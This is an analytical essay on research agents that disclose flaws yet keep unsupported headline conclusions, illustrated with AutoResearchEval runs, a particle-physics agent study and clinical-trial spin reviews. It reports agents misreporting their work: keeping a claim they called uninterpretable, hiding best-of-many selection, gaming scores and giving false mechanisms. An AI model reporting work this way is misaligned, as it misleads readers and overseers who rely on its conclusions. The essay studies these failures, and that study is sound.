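# When AI agents disclose limitations but leave their unsupported conclusions standing

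## What caveats in a report are for, and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as web search and a code sandbox, and then delivers a report. Researchers now give agents whole studies to carry out, from hypothesis to finished paper. The report's conclusion is the claim that readers must decide whether to accept or act on, and it usually appears in the abstract, the summary or the final answer. A caveat is any language that qualifies a claim, from a single "may" to a page on the weaknesses of the data. Caveats are meant to let readers rely on a conclusion only as far as the work supports it. They fail when an agent discloses a flaw that removes the support for its conclusion but still reports the conclusion unchanged.

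### A load forecast and its review

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 research tasks taken from published papers, and ran eight combinations of model and agent software on each task. One task asked whether a light, interpretable model can beat a deep neural network at forecasting heating and cooling loads on small local devices.

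The agent's engineering was careful. It downloaded a real energy dataset, split it in time order and fitted its data scaling only on the training period, which kept test data from leaking into training. It then trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, and compared it with two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input so that a person can see each input's contribution. The abstract opened with the result that the slimmer GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

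The arithmetic is right, but the LSTM had learned almost nothing, with an R² of 0.076. R² is one minus the ratio of a model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average, so the LSTM's squared error was less than 8% below that of a constant guess. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. If the 22.4% is a difference in root-mean-square error, the GAM's R² is 1 − 0.776² × 0.924, or about 0.44. A network with a typical R² would then probably have beaten the GAM and reversed the headline result.

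The agent left the abstract unchanged, even though it identified the problem in a peer-review section at the end of the same report. It wrote there that the central claim depended on a baseline (the method it was comparing the GAM against) that was "almost certainly broken", and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable".

The agent wrote that section because AutoResearchEval's instructions tell it to re-read its report as a sceptical reviewer, append a review, and name the single weakest point in the argument. The instructions do not tell it to revise the abstract, though they do tell it to hedge a one-sentence conclusion in a separate results file if the evidence is weak.

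A conclusion is warranted if the work actually done supports it at the strength and scope stated. The report alone is often not enough to judge this, because an agent can describe work it never did. Fei and colleagues therefore kept a trace of every run, which records the agent's tool calls, outputs and files. They gave each trace to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against a rubric.

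Caveats can bring a conclusion into line with the work in more than one way. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports that the philosopher John Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires. A hedge moves a sentence down that scale, so evidence too weak for an assertion may be enough for a conjecture. A limitation statement names a weakness in the data, method or scope. The limitation is bounding if the weakness narrows where the conclusion holds but leaves the rest supported, and undercutting if it removes the support.

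Fei and colleagues write that their limitations "scope rather than undermine" their findings, in effect calling them bounding. Some clearly are. They studied eight pairings of model and software, and others may fail differently. But they do not report how well their judge agreed with human experts on each failure pattern, which leaves an unknown error in every frequency they give. An author's own label for a limitation therefore doesn't settle whether it is bounding. The broken LSTM is easier to classify, because beating a network that did not train doesn't show that a GAM is good, even in a narrower setting.

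### Five responses to a flaw

An author who finds such a flaw can fix the work, narrow or withdraw the claim, disclose the flaw but leave the claim unchanged, or say nothing.

To repair the load-forecasting study, the agent would have had to get the LSTM working and report the result, whatever it was. The abstract would then include a sentence like "Against an LSTM with a normal fit, the slim GAM's error was lower by x%". The value of x is unknown until the rerun and may be negative. Fei and colleagues mention a second fix, adding the naive-persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. They estimate that either fix would take a single line. That looks optimistic for the LSTM, since a network that fails to train can take a lot of debugging. The persistence baseline would support only a weaker conclusion, because beating a trivial rule shows nothing about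 deep networks.

Designers of research agents hope that self-review will lead the agents to fix their mistakes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes self-reflection as a way for agents to catch and correct their errors before a researcher sees the results, so that the agents "fail loudly rather than silently". It also cites experiments in which language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

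Narrowing the claim doesn't require a new run. The abstract could have read: "A slim GAM forecast the load with the accuracy given below; our LSTM did not train, so we draw no comparison with deep networks." Withdrawing the claim would mean reporting no finding: "We could not establish whether an interpretable model can beat a deep network on this task, because our network failed to train."

Agents do sometimes withdraw claims, but this can be a way to avoid the work of repairing them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write two research papers, then examined the raw model calls and the code. Seven of eleven respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick results or hunt for statistical significance. Instead, the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators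 argued that settling on a negative result too early resembled reward hacking, which is earning a good grade without doing the task.

Repairing, narrowing and withdrawing are all forms of correction, because each stops the report from claiming more than the work supports. The load-forecasting agent stated a limitation that undercut its conclusion but left the conclusion unchanged, which is disclosure without correction. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open scientific problems, lists the same habit among the behaviours that hold agents back. Agents recognise that they have not met a requirement and document the shortfall instead of trying to fix it.

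If the agent had said nothing about the LSTM, its abstract would have contained the same claim, "22.4% lower than the LSTM", so disclosing the limitation without correcting the claim makes no difference to someone who reads only the abstract.

There are also documented cases of agents omitting caveats. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

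### Warranted or not, disclosed or not

An author can disclose the relevant limitation or omit it, whether or not the conclusion is warranted. The load-forecasting run and three variations on it illustrate the four combinations.

| | Limitation disclosed | Limitation undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion warranted | A working LSTM still loses on this dataset, and the agent notes that the data cover one climate. | A working LSTM still loses on this dataset, and the agent never mentions the single climate. |
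| Conclusion unwarranted | The LSTM is broken; the agent admits it in the review and leads the abstract with 22.4%. | The LSTM is broken; the agent leads the abstract with 22.4% and writes no review. |

"Disclosed" has to mean that the report states the limitation that matters, which even a long limitations section can omit. In another AutoResearchEval run, an agent modelled what keeps small firms from adopting new technology and listed five limitations, but it left out the two fatal ones: its ranking of the barriers followed directly from weights it had typed in, and the study answered a different question from the one in the task. That run therefore belongs in the bottom right cell.

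Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data allow, whether or not anyone intends it. An unwarranted headline can be spin in either case.

### Honesty, accuracy and warrant

The bottom left cell, disclosed and unwarranted, is the hard one to judge. Fei and colleagues say that the load-forecasting agent did nothing dishonest, yet they file the case under "unremediated adversarial evidence", a pattern in the integrity group of their taxonomy, alongside metric hacking and concealed negative results. The case would also fit "uncorrected self-awareness", the most frequent of their 45 patterns, which covers agents that identify severe flaws during review and fail to fix them. They put that pattern in a different group, for shallow reasoning and failure to change plans. Much the same conduct can therefore be classed as a failure of either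 integrity or reasoning.

Part of the trouble is that "honest" can refer to three different relations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models state what they believe, distinguishes honesty (whether a statement matches the speaker's belief) from accuracy (whether the belief matches the truth). The third is warrant, or whether the work behind a conclusion supports it. The philosopher Paul Grice separated all three in his rules for conversation, as Gunlogson explains in *De-Maxim-izing Quality*. Grice gave a general instruction to try to say what is true, and under it he placed one rule against saying what you believe to be false and another against saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence".

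A claim's sincerity, truth and evidential support can each fail without the others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a paranoid referee who wrongly believes there was a bribe, although the linesmen's reports are always correct. His call is sincere but untrue. In an AutoResearchEval chemistry task, an agent reported that a reaction strongly favours one of two mirror-image products, by an excess of about 93%. In its own review, the agent called the key comparison "partly circular", because the control was zero by construction, and added that single energy estimates scattered by several times the size of the effect. It still received the maximum automatic score, which depends partly on whether the conclusion matches the published one. The conclusion was therefore right, or close enough for the scorer, even though the agent's evidence could not establish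 it.

The load-forecasting report suggests a conclusion it doesn't support, but whether that makes it dishonest depends on the definition. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. The sentence in the abstract is literally correct, but it invites readers to infer that a simple model can beat a deep network at this task. The agent judged that inference unsupported, which is different from believing it false. An agent trying to deceive its readers would also probably not have put the refutation in the same file. Still, a reader who stops at the abstract comes away with a claim that the agent disavows elsewhere in the file.

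It is also unclear what the agent believed. *The MASK Benchmark* treats a model's belief as whatever it answers consistently, but an agent that leads with a finding in one section and calls it uninterpretable in another is not consistent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate. Including accuracy does not help, because the honesty of the load-forecasting report would then depend partly on whether GAMs beat working LSTMs, which the agent never tested. A judge can instead check the trace to see whether a conclusion is warranted, which requires no theory of what the model believes.

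An agent may also be justified in keeping a conclusion it has criticised. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that finds a security hole in a software library by sound reasoning. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The evaluator identifies no specific error, and in this case it is wrong. The agent accepts the warning but still believes its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. They disagree about whether one should give up the belief or the self-criticism. Agolli argues that requiring an agent to withdraw every conclusion it criticises can discard sound ones, if the agent's reasoning responds to signs of its own soundness that its self-criticism cannot use.

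This argument does little to excuse the load-forecasting agent. The agent's self-criticism named a specific defect and gave a number for it, and AutoResearchEval contained almost no self-criticism that invented a flaw. More importantly, Agolli defends keeping the belief but accepts that the criticism can still call for checking the work, qualifying the report or delaying action, and the agent's abstract contained no qualification.

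A conflict that Grice also noticed tempts agents into this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something on insufficient evidence. An agent asked whether the simple model wins faces this choice whenever the experiment cannot settle the question. If it leads with 22.4% and discloses the limitation at the end, it appears to answer the question without overstating the evidence.

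The value of caveats depends partly on whether a detailed account of limitations should make a reader more confident in the conclusion, less confident, or neither. The small-firms report listed five limitations but missed the fatal ones, and the load-forecasting report named the one that mattered, yet both drew conclusions their evidence didn't support.

Another question is how much credit an agent deserves for disclosing a flaw it doesn't correct. Fei and colleagues tell their LLM judge to give none, and to treat a flaw that an agent names but leaves in place as a problem in its own right. But disclosure can be useful to someone who reads everything. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes four incidents in which agents gamed their scoring. In two of them, the agents had stated the exploit in their own reports before the human operator found it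 in the scores.

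## Which limitations remove the support for a conclusion

The broken baseline removed the support for the load-forecasting agent's main claim, whereas data from a single climate would only have narrowed the claim. The philosopher John Pollock introduced a classification in 1970 and 1974 that helps explain the difference.

### Rebutting, undercutting and bounding

Defeasible reasoning makes a conclusion reasonable to accept without guaranteeing that it is true. New information can require a person to give up the conclusion while still accepting all the evidence that led to it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls such information a defeater.

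A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If you have seen only white swans and conclude that all swans are white, seeing a black swan is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You should stop relying on Herbert's report, but you have learned nothing about swans, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, gives another example. An object that looks red is normally red, but if you learn that it is under red lights, which can make things of other colours look red, you can no longer judge its colour from how it looks, though it may still be red.

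The failed training undercuts the load-forecasting headline without rebutting it. The agent's remark about how well working networks usually fit does rebut it, because it suggests that such a network would probably have beaten the simple model. In a correction, an author who has only lost the support for a claim should draw no conclusion, while one who has good evidence against the claim may have grounds to report the opposite.

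Defeaters can themselves be defeated. Simon's remark about Herbert makes it reasonable again to believe that all swans are white, if Herbert's report was the only reason to doubt it. Similarly, an agent that retrains its network and gets the same ranking has answered the doubt raised by the limitation. On Pollock's account, a conclusion also survives as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. A failed baseline in one of two independent experiments may therefore leave the conclusion supported, though less strongly.

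A grader thus has to know which evidence a conclusion rests on. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoner must know this too. Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater removes support for a claim only if the reasoner also has a belief about what the claim was based on. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this argument. The dispute matters little here, because a grader with the report and the trace can look up what the agent relied on.

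Pollock holds that rebutting and undercutting defeaters cover every case. Bounding limitations fit his scheme if we treat a broad conclusion as containing narrower ones. The fact that data come from only one climate undercuts the claim that simple models forecast loads better everywhere, but not the claim that they do so in that climate. The same limitation can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how broadly the author states the conclusion.

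### A test for graders

A grader can assume the limitation is true and ask whether the evidence in the report still favours the conclusion at the strength and scope stated. If it does, the author can leave the conclusion as it is. If the evidence favours only a narrower or weaker version, the author should state that version. If it favours neither the conclusion nor its denial, the limitation is undercutting, and the author should repair the work or withdraw the claim.

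"Favour" has a standard meaning in probability. Evidence E favours a conclusion C if E is more probable when C is true than when C is false, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly:

P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)

Suppose that in ordinary light 95% of red objects look red and so do 5% of other objects. Red objects are then 19 times as likely to look red as other objects, so someone who starts out 50% confident that an object is red should become 95% confident on seeing that it looks red. Under red lights, 95% of the other objects look red too, so the ratio falls to 1 and confidence should return to 50%. The broken network has the same effect as the red lights, because the simple model would almost certainly have beaten it whether or not the simple model can beat a working network.

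Many limitations weaken the support for a conclusion without removing it. If dim lighting cut the ratio from 19 to 3, confidence would be 75%, which is too low for "the object is red" but enough for "the object is probably red". Hedging is the right correction in that case. It doesn't help when the ratio is 1, because the observer could have said "the object may be red" before looking.

The test starts from the disclosed limitation, so it cannot reveal a flaw that the agent left out. The grader needs the trace to find such a flaw.

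### Why "there may be mistakes" is different

Authors often add a disclaimer that covers everything they have written, such as "this report probably contains errors." Read literally, it conflicts with the report's claims taken together, yet nobody thinks the author should withdraw them all. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) explains why this is puzzling. An author believes each of the many statements in a new book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found errors in the author's earlier books. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

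Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational by itself without the whole collection being rational. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, draws the related lesson that joining separately supported conclusions into one is unreliable. For example, if a report makes 200 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The report's author can be confident of each claim and still expect a mistake somewhere.

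The disclaimer also barely weakens any particular claim. If the author learned for certain that the 200 claims included at least one error, the probability of each would fall only from 99% to about 98.8%. Pollock contrasts the preface with a lottery. Each ticket in a large lottery will probably lose, but if all the other tickets have lost, the last one must be the winner. Finding that all the other claims in a book are true does not make the last one likely to be false. Pollock concludes that the author may keep every claim, and may even claim that the whole book is true. Makinson would not accept the claim about the whole book, and the 13% figure counts against it, but both Pollock and Makinson allow the author to keep asserting the individual claims.

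A limitation such as "the baseline did not train" removes the support for a specific inference, so the headline claim is only as likely as it was before the experiment. An agent that lists this limitation among routine disclaimers makes it look like a general caveat.

General disclaimers are also excusable only when a report makes many claims, each very likely to be right. If a report makes only three claims, each 99% likely to be right, learning that at least one is wrong lowers the probability of each to about 66%. And if half of an agent's headline findings turn out to be wrong, a warning to that effect is a reason to doubt the next finding, even though the warning identifies no particular flaw.

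### Honest limits, false explanation

A report can correctly state where its conclusion holds but be wrong about why. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, found this in a study of coding agents working on a particle physics problem.

Each agent had a simulation in which a muon or an electron passes a single light detector in ice, and had to find out whether the arrival times of the light can distinguish the two particles. Both produce Cherenkov light, which a charged particle gives off when it moves through a material faster than light does. A muon travels in a straight line, and the short stretch of its track whose light points at the detector produces a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds (ns). A good measure is therefore the early share, the fraction of an event's photons that arrive within about 1 ns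 of the first one. In one set of runs at 10 metres, the early share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The main alternative is the standard deviation of the arrival times, which is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres and larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

Eulig wrote four prompts and ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each, for 20 main episodes. Eulig then ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each on every prompt, for another eight episodes.

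| What the prompt gave the agent | Failures, Claude | Failures, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the simulator only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five compulsory steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the early share and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A background section with a false claim that electrons give more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
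| All prompts | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

Eulig counted cases of "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in the agents' final reports. In these cases, the agent's result holds up when someone reruns its method on its own data, but the report has at least one of two problems. Either the agent's explanation conflicts with its own simulation data, or the agent makes a general claim, such as "across all distances", after testing only one or two. The table excludes a further Gemini episode because the agent's result was wrong and its explanation was unsupported. That agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, where its measure did barely better than chance.

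Three of the four Claude failures came from the open-ended prompt, and in each the agent independently made the same mistake. It measured early light as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range, rather than within a fixed time of the first photon. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents inferred that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper early burst. But the electron share was higher because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the time range and most of the light fell in its first quarter. When Eulig used a fixed 1 ns window on the same events, muons had the larger early share.

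The agents had noticed that the separation faded with distance, to 0.51 for both particles at 25 metres, and they limited the claim in their reports. These limits were honest and correct, but they did not correct the explanation, which was false even at 10 metres, where the method worked. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the method to work on any detector that records the early burst well, but the method depends on electron events having many more photons. A grader should therefore apply the test separately to what an agent found, where it holds and why, because a limitation can settle one of these without affecting another.

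Eulig describes these three cases as contradicting the agents' own data, but none of the agents computed the fixed-window share. The contradiction was with data they held, not with a number they had reported. One wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which was literally true of the quantity it had measured. Eulig reads such statements as claims about the underlying physics, which is a judgement, though a reasonable one for agents that went on to explain the result by the shape of the shower.

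The remaining Claude failure, episode 19, is clearer. The agent, like the other four given the same prompt, used the evidence to reject the prompt's false claim about early light. But it did not check its own explanation the same way. It chose the standard deviation as the best measure, saying that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times over 10–15 ns, although its own table gave 6.73 ns for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 ns for electrons. It also dismissed the early share as unreliable in direction, although its table for the 1 ns window showed a higher share for muons at all three distances. It stated no limits on its claim.

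In one of the Gemini failures, the agent disclosed a limitation but did not correct its conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same prompt as episode 19 and also chose the standard deviation. It reported that the ordering reversed at 25 metres, with 8.04 ns for muons and 8.89 ns for electrons, and attributed this to scattering, but still called the measure "a robust indicator". If the reversal were real, the evidence would support a claim about 10 and 20 metres but not a claim of robustness. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the larger standard deviation at 25 metres, so the reversal was a fluctuation, which the agent could not have known from its single run.

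The agents that received the formula had a sound explanation and reported a bounding limitation. All five Claude agents said that the early share became unreliable at 25 metres, where an event has only about four photons. More data would fix this without any change to the measure.

Eulig proposes a check, similar to the grader's test, that turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about which particle will score higher at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, then compares that prediction with the data. This check caught episode 19 and the three Gemini failures. To catch the other three failures, Eulig had to recompute the early share, which requires knowing the right measure in advance. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their success on all seven failures is not an estimate of how many new ones they would catch. An explanation could also pass the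 checks and still be wrong.

The study is small and covers a single simulated problem. Even if the 20 main episodes had all used the same prompt, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 8% and 42%. Eulig classified every episode alone. The Gemini models ran in different software from Claude, so the models are hard to compare. Eulig therefore claims only that the failure exists. That is enough to show that accurate limits on scope don't prove the rest of a conclusion is sound.

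### The case that disclosure is enough

Everything so far assumes that an author should not publish a conclusion without support for it. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, challenge that assumption for research papers.

1. The conclusion of a research paper is a contribution to a debate among experts.
2. The debate advances only if researchers try rival approaches and publish conflicting results, so many published conclusions will be false.
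3. A researcher's total evidence includes the rival results and the long record of failed theories, and it often outweighs the new study. The field still needs to hear about the study.
4. Researchers who understand this may be unable to believe their own conclusions, and a good system should not require them to deceive themselves.
5. An author may therefore properly publish a conclusion that is false, unjustified on the total evidence, and not believed.

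Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays consist of material particles. Bragg knew that Charles Barkla's experiments were evidence against this theory. In a private letter, he called the theory the best model available and added, "I have no right to claim more". The theory was wrong, but it led to valuable research, and Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for related work.

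Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* calls such researchers' attitude endorsement, a commitment to a theory that differs from belief because it also depends on what will help inquiry. For example, the biologist Greger Larson published the claim that people domesticated dogs twice, and put his confidence at "7 out of 10" when a journalist asked. *A Defense of Endorsement* argues that publishing a claim in this way is not insincere because it deceives nobody.

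Even if an author needs neither belief nor justification, the standard that Dang and Bright propose rules out defending the load-forecasting agent on the grounds that a report can state a conclusion and all its weaknesses and let other researchers judge for themselves. They ask authors to imagine having no evidence except the properly conducted study and the literature that the field expects them to consult, and the conclusion has to be justified on that evidence. Bragg could plausibly meet this standard, since his own experiments did show X-rays behaving like particles and the main problem came from Barkla's. The load-forecasting agent could not, because the problem was in its own experiment.

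Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* doesn't help the agent much either. It distinguishes advocating a theory from reporting evidence. A biologist who endorses the theory that dogs were domesticated twice may assert it on that basis, but needs much better grounds to assert that a DNA test gave a certain result, because colleagues will build on that result. The agent's headline reported an experimental comparison, so it needed the stronger grounds. Someone who endorses a claim must also be willing to defend it, but the agent called its own finding uninterpretable.

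Another reply is that researchers can leave contrary evidence out of a paper because their expert readers already know it and allow for it, as Dethier (2022) argues in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*. Dethier imagines a climate scientist, Edward, whose new method suggests that humans have contributed less to global warming than previously thought. Edward knows that, given three decades of research, the most likely explanation is an error in the method. He also knows that media outlets hostile to climate science will pick up the paper. He still writes that the new evidence "strongly indicates" a smaller human contribution. His colleagues take this as a reason to examine the method, but the outlets report the claim as a finding. Dethier thinks Edward acted wrongly, though the same words would have been acceptable at a closed conference of experts.

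People often ask an agent for a report because they lack the time or expertise to do the research, so they are more like Edward's wider public than like his colleagues. Even experts are not much better placed when the flaw is in the agent's own run. Edward's colleagues know the earlier climate research whether or not he mentions it, but no reader knows that a network failed to train until they reach the page that discloses it. The defence therefore works only for experts who read the whole report.

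The view does hold for claims labeled as conjectures. Dang and Bright accept that researchers could write "we also suggest such and such as a candidate for further investigation", and such a suggestion needs little evidence. The view also protects an agent whose sound experiment contradicts most of the literature. That agent can use Dethier's recommended wording, that the present study supports the claim, even if the evidence as a whole does not. The load-forecasting agent could not truthfully have written that its study supported its claim. It could have offered "a simple model may match a deep network on this task" as a hypothesis if it had added in the same place that its experiment gave no evidence either way.

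## Spin in clinical trials: conclusions that survive a failed result

Medical journals contain the best-studied cases of authors keeping a conclusion that their own result failed to support. These cases are easier to judge than most because clinical researchers are supposed to say in advance which result will settle the question.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment being tested or to a comparison, such as a placebo or standard care. Before the trial starts, they name a primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment works. Everything else they measure is secondary. They then calculate a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05. A nonsignificant result does not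 show that the treatment works, so authors who conclude that it does are claiming more than the trial supports. The treatment may still work, because a trial can be too small to detect a real benefit.

### How raters identify spin

Most later reviews of spin follow the method that Boutron and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that clearly identified a primary outcome and had a nonsignificant result for it. Two readers then compared each report's title, abstract and main text with that result. The readers counted a passage as spin, whatever the motive, if it presented the treatment as beneficial despite the nonsignificant result or drew attention away from that result.

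Boutron and colleagues found that 42 of the 72 reports (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusion, 36 (50%) in the main text's conclusion and 13 (18%) in the title.

Authors can spin a failed result in several ways. Some simply write that the treatment works. Others lead with a secondary outcome that reached significance, but if a useless treatment has ten independent secondary outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Highlighting a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit carries the same risk. Authors can also report that the treated patients improved during the trial, but this within-group change ignores how much the comparison group improved. Or they can present a nonsignificant difference as proof that two treatments are equally good, although a small enough trial will fail to find a difference between almost any two treatments.

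### One abstract with three conclusions

An invented trial shows how these strategies combine with disclosure. Researchers randomly assign 200 adults with chronic back pain to a breathing course or an information leaflet. The primary outcome is pain after 12 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pain falls by 15 points in the course group and 12 in the leaflet group. The 3-point difference has a P value of 0.33. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 9 points better with the course to 3 points worse. Sleep quality, one of ten secondary outcomes, is better in the course group, with a P value of 0.03.

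Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, follow Boutron and colleagues in sorting spun conclusions into three levels. Spin is high if the authors do not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, express no uncertainty and do not call for further trials. It is moderate if they do not acknowledge that outcome but either express some uncertainty or call for further trials. It is low if they acknowledge the outcome, or if they both express uncertainty and call for further trials.

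| Version | Conclusion of the abstract | Level of spin |
|---|---|---|
| Failure not acknowledged | "The breathing course reduced pain and improved sleep. Clinicians should offer it to adults with chronic back pain." | High |
| Failure acknowledged, claim kept | "Although the groups did not differ significantly in pain, the breathing course reduced pain and improved sleep. Clinicians should offer it to adults with chronic back pain." | Low |
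| Corrected | "The trial did not show that the breathing course reduces pain more than a leaflet does. The difference in sleep, one of ten secondary outcomes, needs testing in a new trial." | None |

The top two versions make the same claims and the same recommendation, and the trial supports them equally poorly, but one added clause lowers the spin from high to low. The levels therefore depend on what the authors disclose, not on how far their claim goes beyond the evidence. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how easily a reader could discover the problem, because a careful reader of the middle version can discount the claim. But a conclusion rated "low" spin can still be wholly unsupported, as in the middle version, which discloses the problem without correcting the conclusion.

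The corrected version still reports the sleep result, but as something to test, because one success among ten secondary outcomes can't justify a stronger claim.

### How often authors admit the failure and keep the claim

Khan and colleagues applied the scale to 93 cardiovascular trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, published in six leading journals from 2015 to 2017. They found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. In the abstracts' conclusions, they rated the spin low in 30 reports, moderate in 6 and high in 5. (They also give the total as 45, but their breakdowns by strategy and by level both add up to 41.) Nearly three-quarters of the conclusions with spin therefore acknowledged the nonsignificant result, or both hedged and called for more research.

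In *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) studied cancer trials that test whether a new treatment, often a safer or simpler one, is no worse than the standard treatment by more than a set margin. Of the 52 reports on trials that failed to show this, 39 (75%) contained spin. The review also recorded whether the spun conclusions in the abstracts acknowledged the failure. Among conclusions that relied on a secondary outcome or a subgroup, 10 acknowledged it and 9 omitted it. Among those that relied on a trend in the primary outcome, or on a reanalysis of it, 4 acknowledged the failure and 5 omitted it.

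Nineteen of the 52 abstracts had no spin in their conclusions. Even if all 19 admitted the failure, at least 10 of the 29 conclusions that admitted it, or about a third, were still spun. An admission in these abstracts therefore did not reliably mean that the authors had dropped the claim.

Ito and colleagues used a slightly different scale from Khan and colleagues. They reserved the high level for authors who also recommended the treatment for clinical use, and still rated 8 abstracts high. An earlier review of HIV treatments, Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues' *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (2013), found similar reporting. In 11 of 16 trials that had not established noninferiority, the authors still highlighted noninferiority or equivalence and distracted readers with positive secondary results.

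Recent reviews still find spin. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, examined 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, that began enrolling patients in 2015 or later. They found spin in 14 of the 22 reports with a nonsignificant primary outcome and in 9 of the 46 with a significant one. They also judged that the conclusion matched the primary result in 63 of the 71 reports. Spin appeared in 25 reports overall, so at least 17 of those had conclusions that the raters considered aligned with the result. Spin therefore covers more than unwarranted conclusions. The usual problem was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant finding "encouraging".

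Some reviews report much higher figures because they define spin more broadly. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) used a seven-item checklist that includes failing to mention harmful side effects. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) found spin in 130 of 147 small trials of hip and knee replacement. Researchers run such trials to find out whether a full trial would be practical, but in 120 of the reports they emphasised how well the treatment worked. Because the definitions vary so much, readers cannot use these percentages to judge which field is worst or whether spin has become rarer since 2006.

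Spin doesn't seem to require commercial pressure. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin and industry funding or authors' declared conflicts of interest. Ito and colleagues found more spin in trials without commercial funding, with an odds ratio of 5.2, although the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 22. In the myeloma trials, spin appeared in 8 of 12 reports with only nonprofit funding and 14 of 54 with industry funding. The difference was not significant after adjustment for other features of the trials, including whether they met their primary outcome, which industry-funded trials did far more often.

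### What registration and reporting rules have changed

Trial registration was meant to make selective reporting harder. Researchers enter the primary outcome and other details in a public registry before enrolling the first patient, so readers can check the published paper against the plan. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider only trials registered this way.

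*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested whether registered trials contain less spin, using 322 acupuncture trials published from 2013 to 2017. Of these, 78 had a named primary outcome and a nonsignificant result. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 27 of the 52 registered trials (52%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.335), but the sample is too small to rule out a useful effect of registration.

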